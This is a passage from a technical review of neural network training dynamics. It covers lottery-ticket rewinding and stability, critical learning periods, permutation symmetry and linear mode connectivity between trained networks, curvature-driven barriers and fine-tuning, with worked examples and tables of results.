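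Trained copies of stable subnetworks also made more similar predictions. Two copies of the ResNet-20 subnetwork disagreed on about 1,100 test images when it was rewound to step 0, and on about 350 when it was rewound to a stable step. Better accuracy explains only part of this drop, because the maximum possible disagreement given their accuracy fell only from 2,200 to 1,700 images. In full networks, disagreement had shown no relationship to the barrier.

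Other cases fit the pattern. The pruned LeNet, which matches its full network from step 0, is also stable from step 0. So are pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 that train with a low learning rate or a long warm-up. Frankle and Carbin had chosen those settings to make pruning work, without considering stability. But the settings also lower the accuracy that a subnetwork has to match. At the low learning rate, the full ResNet-20 reaches only 88.8%, so the subnetwork that matches it is just half a point more accurate than the one that fails to match the standard network, although the matching subnetwork has about half as many weights.

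Stability and accuracy are correlated across cases, most strongly at certain sparsities. With more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights left, or more than 16.8% of VGG-16's, even randomly pruned networks match the full network's accuracy. Below those levels, only iterative magnitude pruning produces subnetworks that match. These subnetworks become stable and start to match at roughly the same step when 51% to 13% of the weights remain in ResNet-20, and 6.9% to 1.5% in VGG-16. Still sparser subnetworks don't match, but their error falls when they become stable.

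Stability can't be a general requirement for accuracy, because the full ResNet-20 trains well from random weights even though it is unstable there. Stability seems to matter when a network has little spare capacity. Frankle and colleagues did not vary stability while holding everything else fixed, so a better early state could be the cause of both stability and accuracy.

### Why rewinding works

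Pruning and rewinding each move the network in weight space, and training must then find a good solution again with fewer weights. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the solutions from successive rounds of pruning. When they rewound ResNet-20 to step 2,000, each solution was linearly connected to the next, sparser one, and both matched the full network's accuracy. When they rewound to step 0 or 250, the solutions were neither connected nor as accurate as the full network. ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same contrast between rewinding to step 5,000 and rewinding to earlier steps.

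They concluded that a successful mask defines a set of weight settings, all with the same weights at zero, that passes through the low-error region around the previous solution. On ImageNet, each matching solution was connected to the next, but there was a barrier between the first and the last. The rule holds only at higher sparsities. After the first round of pruning, there can be a barrier between two matching solutions, since a network with 80% of its weights still has many good solutions.

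The mask guarantees that a good solution exists, but SGD can find it only if the rewound network tolerates losing another 20% of its weights. Paul, Chen and colleagues tested this by randomly changing the rewound network's weights by as much as pruning does. Whenever pruning produced a matching network, training also returned to the same linearly connected region after the random change. Rewinding to a later step therefore works because networks become more tolerant of weight changes as they train, which also explains why the barriers fall in the branching experiments.

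Curvature limits how much a single round can remove. Suppose the loss around a trained solution is a bowl, with curvature λᵢ in direction i, and that a rise of ε in the loss is acceptable. The weights can then move a distance rᵢ along that direction, where rᵢ² = 2ε/λᵢ. If pruning moves the network a distance R and leaves a random set of directions free, retraining can probably get back below the limit only if the pruned fraction f satisfies

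f < (1/D) Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

where D is the number of weights before pruning. With ε = 0.01 and R = 1, a curvature of 0.001 in every direction would allow 95% of the weights to go. A curvature of 0.1 would allow only 17%.

The formula predicted quite well when random pruning would fail in real networks. As networks become sparser, the surface around their solutions becomes sharper and the formula allows a smaller fraction of weights to be pruned at once, so pruning has to proceed in small rounds. Removing the smallest weights did slightly better than the formula allows, because it moves the network in flatter directions than random pruning does. Retraining then creates new small weights to prune in the next round. When Paul, Chen and colleagues chose the fraction separately for each round, they reached the same sparsity on CIFAR-100 in 7 rounds instead of 11.

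### Changing signs, sizes and positions

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) used rewound subnetworks to test which features of the early weights matter. The study began by tracking ResNet-20 over its first 4,000 steps, or ten epochs. In the first ten steps, the gradients are very large and many weights change sign. Accuracy reaches 55% after the first epoch, approaches 80% by step 2,000 and ends at 91.5%. Gradient sizes fall to a minimum after about 200 steps and then rise to a steady level by step 500. After that, the weights keep changing in the same ways, but more and more slowly.

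They then altered the subnetwork's weights at step 500 or step 2,000, finished training, and compared the result with the same subnetwork left unaltered and with one rewound to step 0.

| Change to the subnetwork's weights | Made at step 500 | Made at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs, take the sizes from step 0 | no better than step 0 | partly preserves the benefit |
| Keep the sizes, take the signs from step 0 | clearly better than step 0 | partly preserves the benefit |
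| Shuffle the weights within each layer | no better than step 0 | no better than step 0 |
| Shuffle within each layer, only among weights of the same sign | slightly better than a full shuffle | much better than a full shuffle |
| Add random noise, in units of the layer's initial spread | withstands 0.5 to 1 units, benefit gone above that | withstands 1 unit, some benefit left at 2 |

Shuffling the weights within a layer keeps their overall distribution the same but fails to preserve the benefit, which shows that the benefit depends on which weight has which value. Drawing random numbers from a better distribution therefore could not create the state at step 500.

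Larger changes generally lowered final accuracy more. Across all the alterations, the correlation between the size of the change and final accuracy was −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000. Swapping signs or magnitudes between steps fitted this pattern worst, because changes of similar size had very different effects. Networks tolerated noise better at step 2,000, which agrees with the growing tolerance of single changes that Kwok and colleagues later measured with barriers.

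Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) had found in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that small pruned networks could train well from new weights as long as each weight kept its original sign. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos concluded from their result for signs that this fails in deeper networks.

*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) traced the failure to the normalisation layers. Each of these layers has a few parameters that rescale its signals, and their sizes matter more than their signs, since the scaling factors start at 1 and stay positive. Oh and colleagues took a pruned network, kept the signs of its weights and its trained normalisation parameters, and gave the weights random sizes. The network trained about as well as before and ended linearly connected to the original solution. When they also randomised or reset the normalisation parameters, keeping the signs gave no benefit.

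They then changed the pruning procedure so that it no longer depended on trained normalisation parameters. At every step, the network used a random blend of its current normalisation parameters and their initial values, so it had to perform well with either. The resulting mask and signs could be applied to any random initialisation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 27% of its weights reached 74.7% accuracy, close to the full network's 75.3%, compared with 73.2% using signs from ordinary pruning. With 14% of the weights, it reached 73.7%, further below the full network.

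The right signs and mask can replace the early state, so it is less special than it seemed in 2020. But the signs come from a trained network, so the information comes from the end of training and not from a lucky initialisation. In the two-weight model, any two positive starting weights lead to a solution where both are positive, whatever their sizes, which shows why signs could be enough to choose a region.

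Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied a toy task built from logical clauses. They found that winning tickets correspond to places where the initial network's features are already close to their final form and interfere little with one another. Selecting subnetworks by the distance between initial and final features often worked better than selecting them by weight size. This supports the original idea that winning tickets come from a lucky draw of initial weights, though only in a setting simple enough to list the correct features. For deeper networks, *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes rewinding to an early epoch as more reliable than rewinding to initialisation.

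### What the network needs from the data

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also tested which information in the training data produces a good early state. They trained ResNet-20 on altered data, then ran the whole pruning procedure with the resulting weights as the new initialisation.

Training on random labels for up to ten epochs was no better than starting from random weights, and longer training did harm. Training without labels did help. The network learned to identify whether each image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that requires no labels for what the image shows. After 40 epochs of this, pruning worked as well as it did after 500 steps, or 1.25 epochs, of ordinary training. The network can therefore reach a good state without labels, but it takes 32 times as long.

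Forty epochs of training on blurred images with correct labels also worked. Training on blurred images with rotation instead of labels failed in ResNet-20 at every length tested, although it succeeded in VGG-13. The mask also had to suit the starting point. Forty epochs of rotation training did not improve networks that were already pruned, and it made one that started from its step-500 weights worse.

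In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), Paul, Larsen and colleagues varied which images the network saw before the rewinding point. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, training on all the images produced matching subnetworks after 400 steps but not after 200. They then ranked the images by difficulty, measured as the average size of ten networks' errors on each image. Training for 200 steps on only the easiest images gave as good a starting point as 400 steps on all of them. Training on only the hardest images was little better than no training at all, even though such images matter later for the accuracy of full networks.

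Early training on a small random subset of images, repeated as often as necessary, did at least as well as early training on the full dataset for the same number of steps. For CIFAR-100, about 4% of the images was enough. With half of the labels randomised, ordinary early training was no better than random initialisation. Early training on the easiest images still worked, because images with wrong labels rank as hard and are left out.

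These starting points come before the full network is stable. Even so, a smaller average barrier between copies of the full network was associated with more accurate subnetworks later, and it was a better predictor of their accuracy than the full network's accuracy at the rewinding point. So the full network's stability can be useful as a continuous measure long before the barrier reaches zero.

### Critical periods

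In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early development when poor sensory input does lasting harm. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye during this time never sees normally with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar period in image classifiers. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, trained a convolutional network on them for a number of epochs, and then trained it on clear images for another 160.

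If the images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was higher, reaching up to three times its normal level. Blurring them for only 40 epochs did the most damage when it began at around epoch 30, and almost none when it began late in training. The sensitive period was sharper in ResNet-18, and the damage was greater in deeper networks.

The kind of change mattered as much as its timing. Flipping the images upside down or renaming the classes did no lasting harm. Renaming the classes, unlike giving each image a random label, keeps the same images grouped together. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. A network trained on blurred images learns that images contain no fine detail, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

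Achille and colleagues explained the timing with the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, it equals the first-derivative term of the Hessian. The total Fisher information rose sharply early in training, then fell while accuracy was still improving, and the sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. They suggested that training passes through a steep, narrow region and then enters a wide valley, where the network can no longer reorganise itself. But the match between the two curves is a correlation, and the case that the network becomes trapped has since weakened.

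Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that the effect of regularisation, which discourages overfitting, also depends on when it is applied. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and switched weight decay on or off partway through. Removing it after about 100 epochs did no harm. Adding it only from epoch 50 raised the test error from 5% to 7%, even though the weights still moved substantially after the switch. The effect of data augmentation depended much less on timing.

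The run with weight decay from epoch 50 and the run with weight decay throughout finish on the same loss surface, but the run that adds it late generalises worse. The shape of that final surface therefore can't fully explain the benefit of weight decay. The region the network has reached by epoch 50 also matters.

### Is the damage permanent?

The blurring results seem to conflict. Forty epochs of blurred images gave Frankle, Schwab and Morcos a good starting point for pruning, while Achille and colleagues found that blurring for about that long or longer did lasting harm. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. After the blurred phase, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos trained as if from a new initialisation, with the full learning-rate schedule. Achille and colleagues cut the rate by 3% every epoch from the start, so it was at 30% of its initial value after 40 epochs and 5%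 after 100. Their networks therefore had to learn fine detail with much smaller steps.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested the effect of the learning rate. He reproduced the damage in ResNet-18, and resetting the learning rate to its initial value when training switched to clear images almost closed the gap. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy, and restarting below the scheduled rate widened the gap.

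Achille and colleagues had argued against such an explanation because they also saw a critical period at a constant learning rate. But that rate was 0.001, 50 times lower than their usual starting rate, and Pawlak's results suggest that a constant low rate also hinders recovery. A large part of the critical period therefore comes from how training continues after the early harm, which is mostly reversible.

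Pawlak found that pre-training on only 1,000 images before continuing on the full dataset causes similar damage, and that resetting the learning rate removes it entirely. Resetting works less well when only some classes have corrupted images early in training. In those runs, the networks later mistook clear images of other classes for the classes they had first seen in corrupted form.

It is less clear which layers are damaged. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of an early language in speech models, takes the different effects of blurring and flipping as a sign that early learning is entrenched in the most basic representations. But in Achille and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements, blurring mainly weakened the middle layers and strengthened the upper ones, and hardly affected the lowest.

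Making early training easier can also help slightly. In *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) switched off Mixup, which augments data by blending pairs of images and their labels, for up to the first 20 of 500 epochs. Leaving it off for 15 epochs raised one ResNet's mean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.87% to 80.18%, with 11 runs per setting. Accuracy rose by up to 1.4 points in most other settings, but leaving Mixup off for 20 epochs lowered a deeper ResNet's mean accuracy on the same dataset by 1.8 points, and its results varied widely between runs. Switching Mixup off for 20 epochs midway through or late in training had no effect.

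Liu and colleagues found that leaving Mixup off for 25 epochs lowered accuracy by 3 points, and interpreted this as the end of a short sensitive period. But if a sensitive period had ended, a longer delay should lower accuracy at least as much, and leaving Mixup off for 45 epochs lowered it by only 0.7 points. They also report that gradients sometimes explode when Mixup starts abruptly, so a few failed runs may account for the 3-point drop.

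### Why the early periods have different lengths

Researchers use "early phase" for periods that range from one epoch to a hundred.

| Intervention or comparison | Outcome | Length of the early period |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding a pruned ResNet-20 | subnetwork matches the full network | 500 steps, just over 1 epoch |
| Different SGD noise in the full ResNet-20 | copies end linearly connected | 2,000 steps, 5 epochs |
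| Switching off Mixup | small gain in accuracy | up to 20 of 500 epochs |
| Blurring the images | lasting loss of accuracy | 40 to 60 epochs |
| Switching weight decay on or off | loss of accuracy | about 50 to 100 epochs |

One reason is that the disturbances differ in size and persistence. SGD noise changes direction at every step and partly cancels out, whereas blurring pushes the weights the same way throughout. Training on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with batches of 128 images takes about 15,600 steps. If each step pushed the weights a distance of 1 and nothing pulled them back, independent random pushes would move them about √15,600, or 125, while pushes in a constant direction would move them 15,600. A network can therefore be stable to SGD noise at epoch 5 and still be vulnerable to blurring at epoch 30.

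Two full networks on opposite sides of a barrier are usually equally accurate, so the end of the unstable period marks when noise stops affecting which region training reaches, but does not show when accuracy becomes fixed. Blurring and missing weight decay, however, change the accuracy itself. A pruned network is affected in both ways, which may be why its period of sensitivity ends so early. It may need only a starting point that training can use, even if the final region is not yet settled.

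The length of a critical period also depends on the training recipe. Achille and colleagues found that more weight decay makes the period longer and less sharp, and Pawlak's restarts show that the learning rate used afterwards determines how much damage remains. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier work had no systematic way to identify the epoch when a critical period ends, and proposes a method for finding it during training.

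In the first few hundred steps of an ordinary run, a network's accuracy rises, its curvature changes and its weights move away from their random values, all at the same time. Interventions can separate these processes, but passive measurement can't. Rotation training showed that a network can reach a useful state without learning the labels, and shuffling showed that the new distribution of weights is not what makes the state useful. Paul, Larsen and colleagues found that easy images shorten the training needed before pruning but make a learning-rate warm-up less effective, so these two uses of early training need different data.

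## Whether separately trained networks occupy separate basins

The branching experiments use a barrier between two trained copies of a network as evidence that SGD noise led them to different solutions. But because of permutation symmetry, two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function and still have a high barrier between them. A barrier alone therefore doesn't show whether early noise led to solutions that compute different functions or only to reordered copies of one solution. To tell these cases apart, researchers reorder the neurons of one network to match the other and measure the barrier again.

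### One function, two orders

A ReLU neuron passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones, so relu(3) is 3 and relu(−3) is 0. Two such neurons are enough to return the input unchanged:

relu(x) − relu(−x) = x

For x = 3 this gives 3 − 0, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3. The table lists the same two neurons in both orders, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight.

| Network | First neuron (in, out) | Second neuron (in, out) | Output |
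|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0. On the straight line between A and B, every weight is A's weight times a number s that goes from 1 to −1, and the output is s²x. For x = 1 the squared error is (s² − 1)², which is the same as the loss between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight model, so the barrier is also 1.

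The number of such copies grows very quickly with network size. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50. Nothing makes two runs from different random weights put corresponding neurons in the same positions, so one would expect a barrier between them even if their solutions differed only in the order of their neurons.

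In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that solutions found by SGD will probably have no barrier between them once the reordering of hidden units is taken into account. They called the conjecture bold and reported that extensive experiments had failed to refute it.

The formal statement in *REPAIR* (2022) covers only sufficiently wide networks. It is also a strong claim, because each solution gets a single reordering that must work with all the other solutions. A weaker version would allow a different reordering for each pair of networks. Most experiments compare networks in pairs, so they support the weaker version more directly.

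### How weight matching works

Weight matching, the fastest of the three methods that Ainsworth and colleagues developed, looks for the neuron order that brings the two sets of weights closest together. The score for pairing a neuron in A with a neuron in B is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights. In the example, A's first neuron scores −2 with B's first neuron and 2 with B's second. Keeping the order gives a total of −4 and swapping gives 4, so the method swaps the neurons, which reduces the squared distance between the networks from 16 to 0.

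With one hidden layer, finding the best pairing is a linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly. With more hidden layers, the best order in one layer depends on the order in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their method holds the order fixed in all layers but one, solves the assignment for that layer, and repeats this for other layers until nothing changes. The method takes between a few seconds and a few minutes and needs no data.

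The second method runs training images through both networks and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. The third starts from the weight-matching result and adjusts the neuron order to lower the loss at the midpoint of the line between the two networks. It found the best orders but took far more computation.

### Where matching succeeds and where it fails

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, and after weight matching the midpoint had a lower test loss than either network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 kept a barrier at their normal width, but Ainsworth and colleagues found that the barrier shrank as they widened the networks. It reached zero for a wide enough ResNet-20, the first such result for two independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67%.

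Either the methods fail to find a good ordering of the hidden units in narrow networks, or narrow networks differ in some way that no reordering can undo. Narrow networks have similar training curves from run to run, so Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that symmetries other than reordering also matter.

Early in training, matching also failed to find an order of the neurons that connected two networks. A later paper, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), reports that a single order, usually computed from the finished networks, connects them at every stage of training. Its experiments include VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. This suggests that a good order existed early on, but that the half-trained weights did not contain enough information to find it.

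The barrier after matching is only an upper limit on the barrier under the best ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that there are so many orderings that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network.

Some of the remaining barrier can come from averaging. Suppose two matched neurons respond to images with equal variance and a correlation of 0.4. Their average has only (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%, of the original variance. If ten layers in a row lost the same share, less than 3% would remain. *REPAIR* documents this variance collapse in averaged networks, whose deeper neurons respond almost identically to every input, and corrects it by renormalising the signals.

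Whether the conjecture holds also depends on how the solutions arose. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions by hand that no reordering of hidden units connects linearly, so linear connectivity must depend on the training procedure as well as the architecture. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions found by two optimisers, AdamW and Muon. In a small two-layer network, the two optimisers reach perfect solutions that not even a curved path can join without raising the loss. In larger GPT-2 models, a straight line between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution crossed a high loss barrier, but a curved path of low loss joined them.

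### Why width helps

*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu, 2025) studies networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Once the hidden layer is wide enough, the barrier after reordering shrinks to zero at least as fast as m^(−1/2), where m is the number of neurons. At that rate, halving the barrier takes four times as many neurons. The rate does not get worse as the number of inputs grows.

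At smaller widths, the barrier follows a double descent, falling, rising and then falling again as width increases, so a somewhat wider network can have a higher barrier than a narrower one. The learning rate also affects the barrier, because above a certain value training suddenly favours solutions that use fewer neurons.

Very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered to be connected by a low-loss straight line. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports such lines between independently trained networks with 8,192 neurons per hidden layer, and between VGG-11 networks 16 times the usual width. The only correction is temperature calibration, a rescaling of the final outputs that changes the network's confidence but not its predicted class.

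Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, explain why this works. Let a_A and a_B be the signals in one layer of the two networks, and W_A and W_B the weights that read them. If the layer's average signal is ½(a_A + a_B), the next layer of the averaged network computes

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A)

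The last two terms are interference, in which one network's weights act on the other's signals. In very wide networks these terms nearly vanish, and the two computations run side by side in one set of weights. The signal halves at every layer, so after 11 layers the output is the sum of the two networks' outputs divided by 2,048. The averaged network predicts the same class as the sum of the two networks' outputs, but with far too little confidence, which temperature calibration fixes.

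Ito and colleagues then looked for reorderings that reduce the interference at smaller widths, instead of ones that make the weights similar. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three pairs of networks.

| Network and dataset | Original networks | Plain average | Average after weight matching | Average after reducing interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
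| ResNet-20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, twice as wide, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

For the widest network, weight matching was no better than not reordering, although a good reordering existed. The failure of weight matching is therefore weak evidence that two networks can't be connected.

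After a good reordering of the units, the loss can stay flat along the line between two networks even if they learned different things, because the averaged network is accurate by containing both originals. Ito and colleagues applied the same reordering method to a network trained on handwritten digits and another trained to recognise clothing. When they added the weights, the resulting network was nearly as accurate on both datasets as averaging the two networks' outputs.

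### Mixture-of-experts models and pre-trained transformers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, several small networks, the experts, process the input, and a gate sets how much each one contributes. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, extended weight matching to such layers. Reordering the experts or adding the same amount to every gate score leaves the function unchanged. They proved that, under mild conditions, the gate has no other symmetries as long as it uses at least two experts at a time. Adding the same amount to every gate score does not affect the barrier, so of these two symmetries, only the order of the experts matters for matching.

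Tran and colleagues' algorithm first pairs up the experts and then matches the neurons inside each pair. It compares experts either by their gate weights or by a summary of their internal weights that does not depend on neuron order. Four experts have only 24 possible orders, so the researchers could check them all. In 12-layer vision transformers, each method chose orders that closed at least 96% of the gap between no alignment and the best order, on average over ten pairs of models.

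Researchers found low-loss lines between models with 2 to 16 experts, on both image and text tasks. But they inserted new mixture-of-experts layers into existing transformers and trained only those layers, so the rest of the network was the same in both models. Aligning such models is much easier than aligning models that share no weights.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned separately pre-trained models. A transformer has more symmetries than a simple network. Reordering its attention heads (the parts that let each word or image patch draw on others) leaves its output unchanged, and so does rotating the shared channel that carries information between layers, if every layer that reads or writes it compensates. Li and Shen started from weight matching, then used gradient descent to adjust the continuous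 transformations to lower the loss along the line between the models. These transformations never change what either model computes. The table gives the remaining loss barriers, on ImageNet for the vision transformers (ViT) and on Wikipedia text for the Pythia language models.

| Model | No alignment | Weight matching | Earlier gradient-based method | Both models adjusted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
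| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Weight matching barely helped and sometimes made the barrier higher. Adjusting both models removed about 95% of the barrier for the billion-weight Pythia. The remaining barrier of 0.23 raises perplexity about 26% above its value at the endpoints. The barrier of 0.18 for the 160-million-weight Pythia, which Li and Shen call near zero, raises it by about 20%. The barrier stayed low for Pythia with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that the barrier depends on training data, initialisation and the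 course of training as well as size.

They also proved that transforming both models gives no more freedom than transforming one. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia from 0.27 to 0.18, so the one-sided search had not found the best alignment. The barriers in the last column could also be higher than the best alignment would give.

Some transformers have fewer symmetries than others. Each attention head compares words using a query matrix and a key matrix. In the original design, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key matrix. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order, removes most of this freedom. For a head with 64 dimensions, the number of free values drops from 4,096 to 64. They also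 found that whether two transformers are linearly connected after alignment depends strongly on the position encoding. Pythia uses rotary encoding, which may be why Li and Shen could leave out the query and key transformations for Pythia without raising the barrier, while leaving them out raised it for a vision transformer.

### Runs that diverge from the same start

If SGD noise only affected the order of the neurons in the final solution, matching the neurons of two diverged runs should remove the barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues tested this on pairs of ResNet-20 runs that were identical except for one tiny change to the weights. They applied the matching algorithms from *Git Re-Basin* to the trained networks, but this did not lower the barriers.

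Kwok and colleagues conclude that the early change leads to networks that compute different things. Weight matching did not lower the barrier between these networks at all, although it lowers the barrier at least somewhat between networks started from different random weights, even when other methods do better. Kwok and colleagues also used a measure that ignores neuron order to compare the networks' internal responses to images. The responses differed more when the change was larger or came earlier, and when the barrier was higher.

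This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because networks without a barrier also responded somewhat differently from each other, so the differences are a matter of degree. Frankle and colleagues had found that the number of images on which two copies disagree is unrelated to the barrier.

Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better, more compute-intensive alignment method might lower the barrier, but they consider it unlikely. The 2026 results make this caveat more serious, since weight matching left large gaps in ResNets that another reordering closed. Weight matching also starts its search from the existing order. For two runs from the same start, that order is already plausible, so the search may stop close to it. But even if a reordering that reduces interference removed the barrier, it would not show that the runs had found the same solution, because the same technique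 can combine a digit classifier and a clothing classifier.

Early noise most likely leads to different solutions, not just to the same solution with its units in a different order, although the experiment does not prove this. The result does not contradict the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, because the conjecture concerns wide networks and this ResNet-20 has the usual width.

### Barriers made of curvature and noise

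Even where the loss is flat between two solutions, SGD noise tends to push a network back towards the nearer end, because the valley is narrower in the middle. Di Carlo and colleagues explain this drift with a valley in two dimensions:

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x²

Here x is the position across the valley, y is the position along its floor, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls at y. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0, so a network there would never move without noise.

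We can model SGD noise as random kicks of strength T, which push x away from zero while the valley walls pull it back. At a fixed y, the two effects balance when the average of x² is T/g(y), so x stays closer to zero where the valley is narrower.

A network away from the floor also feels a force along the valley. That force is −½ g′(y) x², where g′(y) is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. It always points towards the wider part of the valley, whichever wall the network is on. If x settles much faster than y changes, one can replace x² by its average, which gives

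dy/dt = −½ T g′(y)/g(y) + noise

The right-hand side is minus the slope of ½ T ln g(y), plus noise. The network therefore moves along the floor as if on a hill of that height, although the loss there is flat. Di Carlo and colleagues write this effective potential as T ln g(y), without the ½. Their expression is exact for two steep directions with the same curvature, and each additional steep direction adds another ½ T ln g(y).

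The chance that a run crosses the path depends strongly on the number of steep directions. Suppose the curvature is four times as high in the middle of the path as at the ends. With one steep direction, a network that wanders for long enough is half as likely to be at a given point in the middle as at a given point near an end. With 100 steep directions, the ratio is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Nothing blocks the path, but in the real networks the curvature rose in all the directions that Di Carlo and colleagues measured, which is why they say that noise effectively forbids the crossing.

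This also explains how noise could push a network slightly uphill in their experiment. A slope in the loss adds to the effective potential, but the narrowing outweighs it if T is large enough.

Because an ordinary SGD run leaves the path, the researchers let the network take 15 free steps and then moved it back to the nearest point on the path. Moving it back after every step would have removed the drift, since the force behind it comes from the network's movements across the valley. The drift was stronger with Adam or with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next.

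The model uses simple random noise, which differs from SGD noise. The low-loss paths are also a biased sample because they all come from one search method, and other paths between the same networks might narrow less. Di Carlo and colleagues partly address this bias by finding a similar rise in curvature along straight lines between network copies that branched from one training run.

In those branched runs, the curvature barrier persists at later branching points than the loss barrier does. The researchers divided the highest value on the line by the lowest, once for loss and once for sharpness. The loss ratio was larger when the copies branched early, and the sharpness ratio was larger when they branched later, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for two networks on CIFAR-100. The exact point where the ratios cross means little, because loss and sharpness are different quantities.

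### What a barrier establishes

A barrier between two networks shows that the loss surface is not convex between those two points. This matters to anyone who wants to average the networks as they are, whatever the barrier's cause. It is much weaker evidence about how many kinds of solution there are, because each solution has so many copies with reordered hidden units that almost any two independent runs would have a barrier between them, even if training could find only one function.

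Loss barriers that remain after alignment are better evidence of different solutions than barriers measured before it, but the strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the search finds good alignments. Weight matching has missed good alignments in ResNets and large transformers. A successful search shows that a straight low-loss line connects versions of the two networks, but the networks may still compute different functions, and the low-loss region between them may be too narrow for SGD to cross.

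Branching experiments are easier to interpret when they find no barrier. Copies that branch late from one training run are linearly connected without any reordering of their neurons, so they have kept the same neuron order as well as reaching similar loss. Copies of a pre-trained network also start with their neurons in the same order, so a barrier that appears between them during fine-tuning is less likely to be caused by neuron order alone.

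## Fine-tuned image models compared with models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning two copies of a pre-trained network is close to a branching experiment in which the copies share an entire earlier training run. A network that has trained for a long time is stable to SGD noise, so the two fine-tuned copies should have no loss barrier between them, unlike two networks trained on the same task from random weights.

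The analogy is loose because fine-tuning also changes the loss landscape. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) defines transfer learning as starting from weights trained on one task and dataset when the new task or data differ. Some layers usually start from new weights. For example, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes needs a new output layer to tell 345 kinds of object apart. The pre-trained weights are therefore a good solution to the old loss but may be far from a good solution to the new one.

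For example, suppose the two-weight model has learned to return 1 and has weights (1, 1). If the new task is to return 2, the loss becomes (w₁w₂ − 2)². Gradient flow still can't cross the line w₁ = −w₂, which is 1.41 away from the start, so fine-tuning runs with modest noise all end near (1.41, 1.41).

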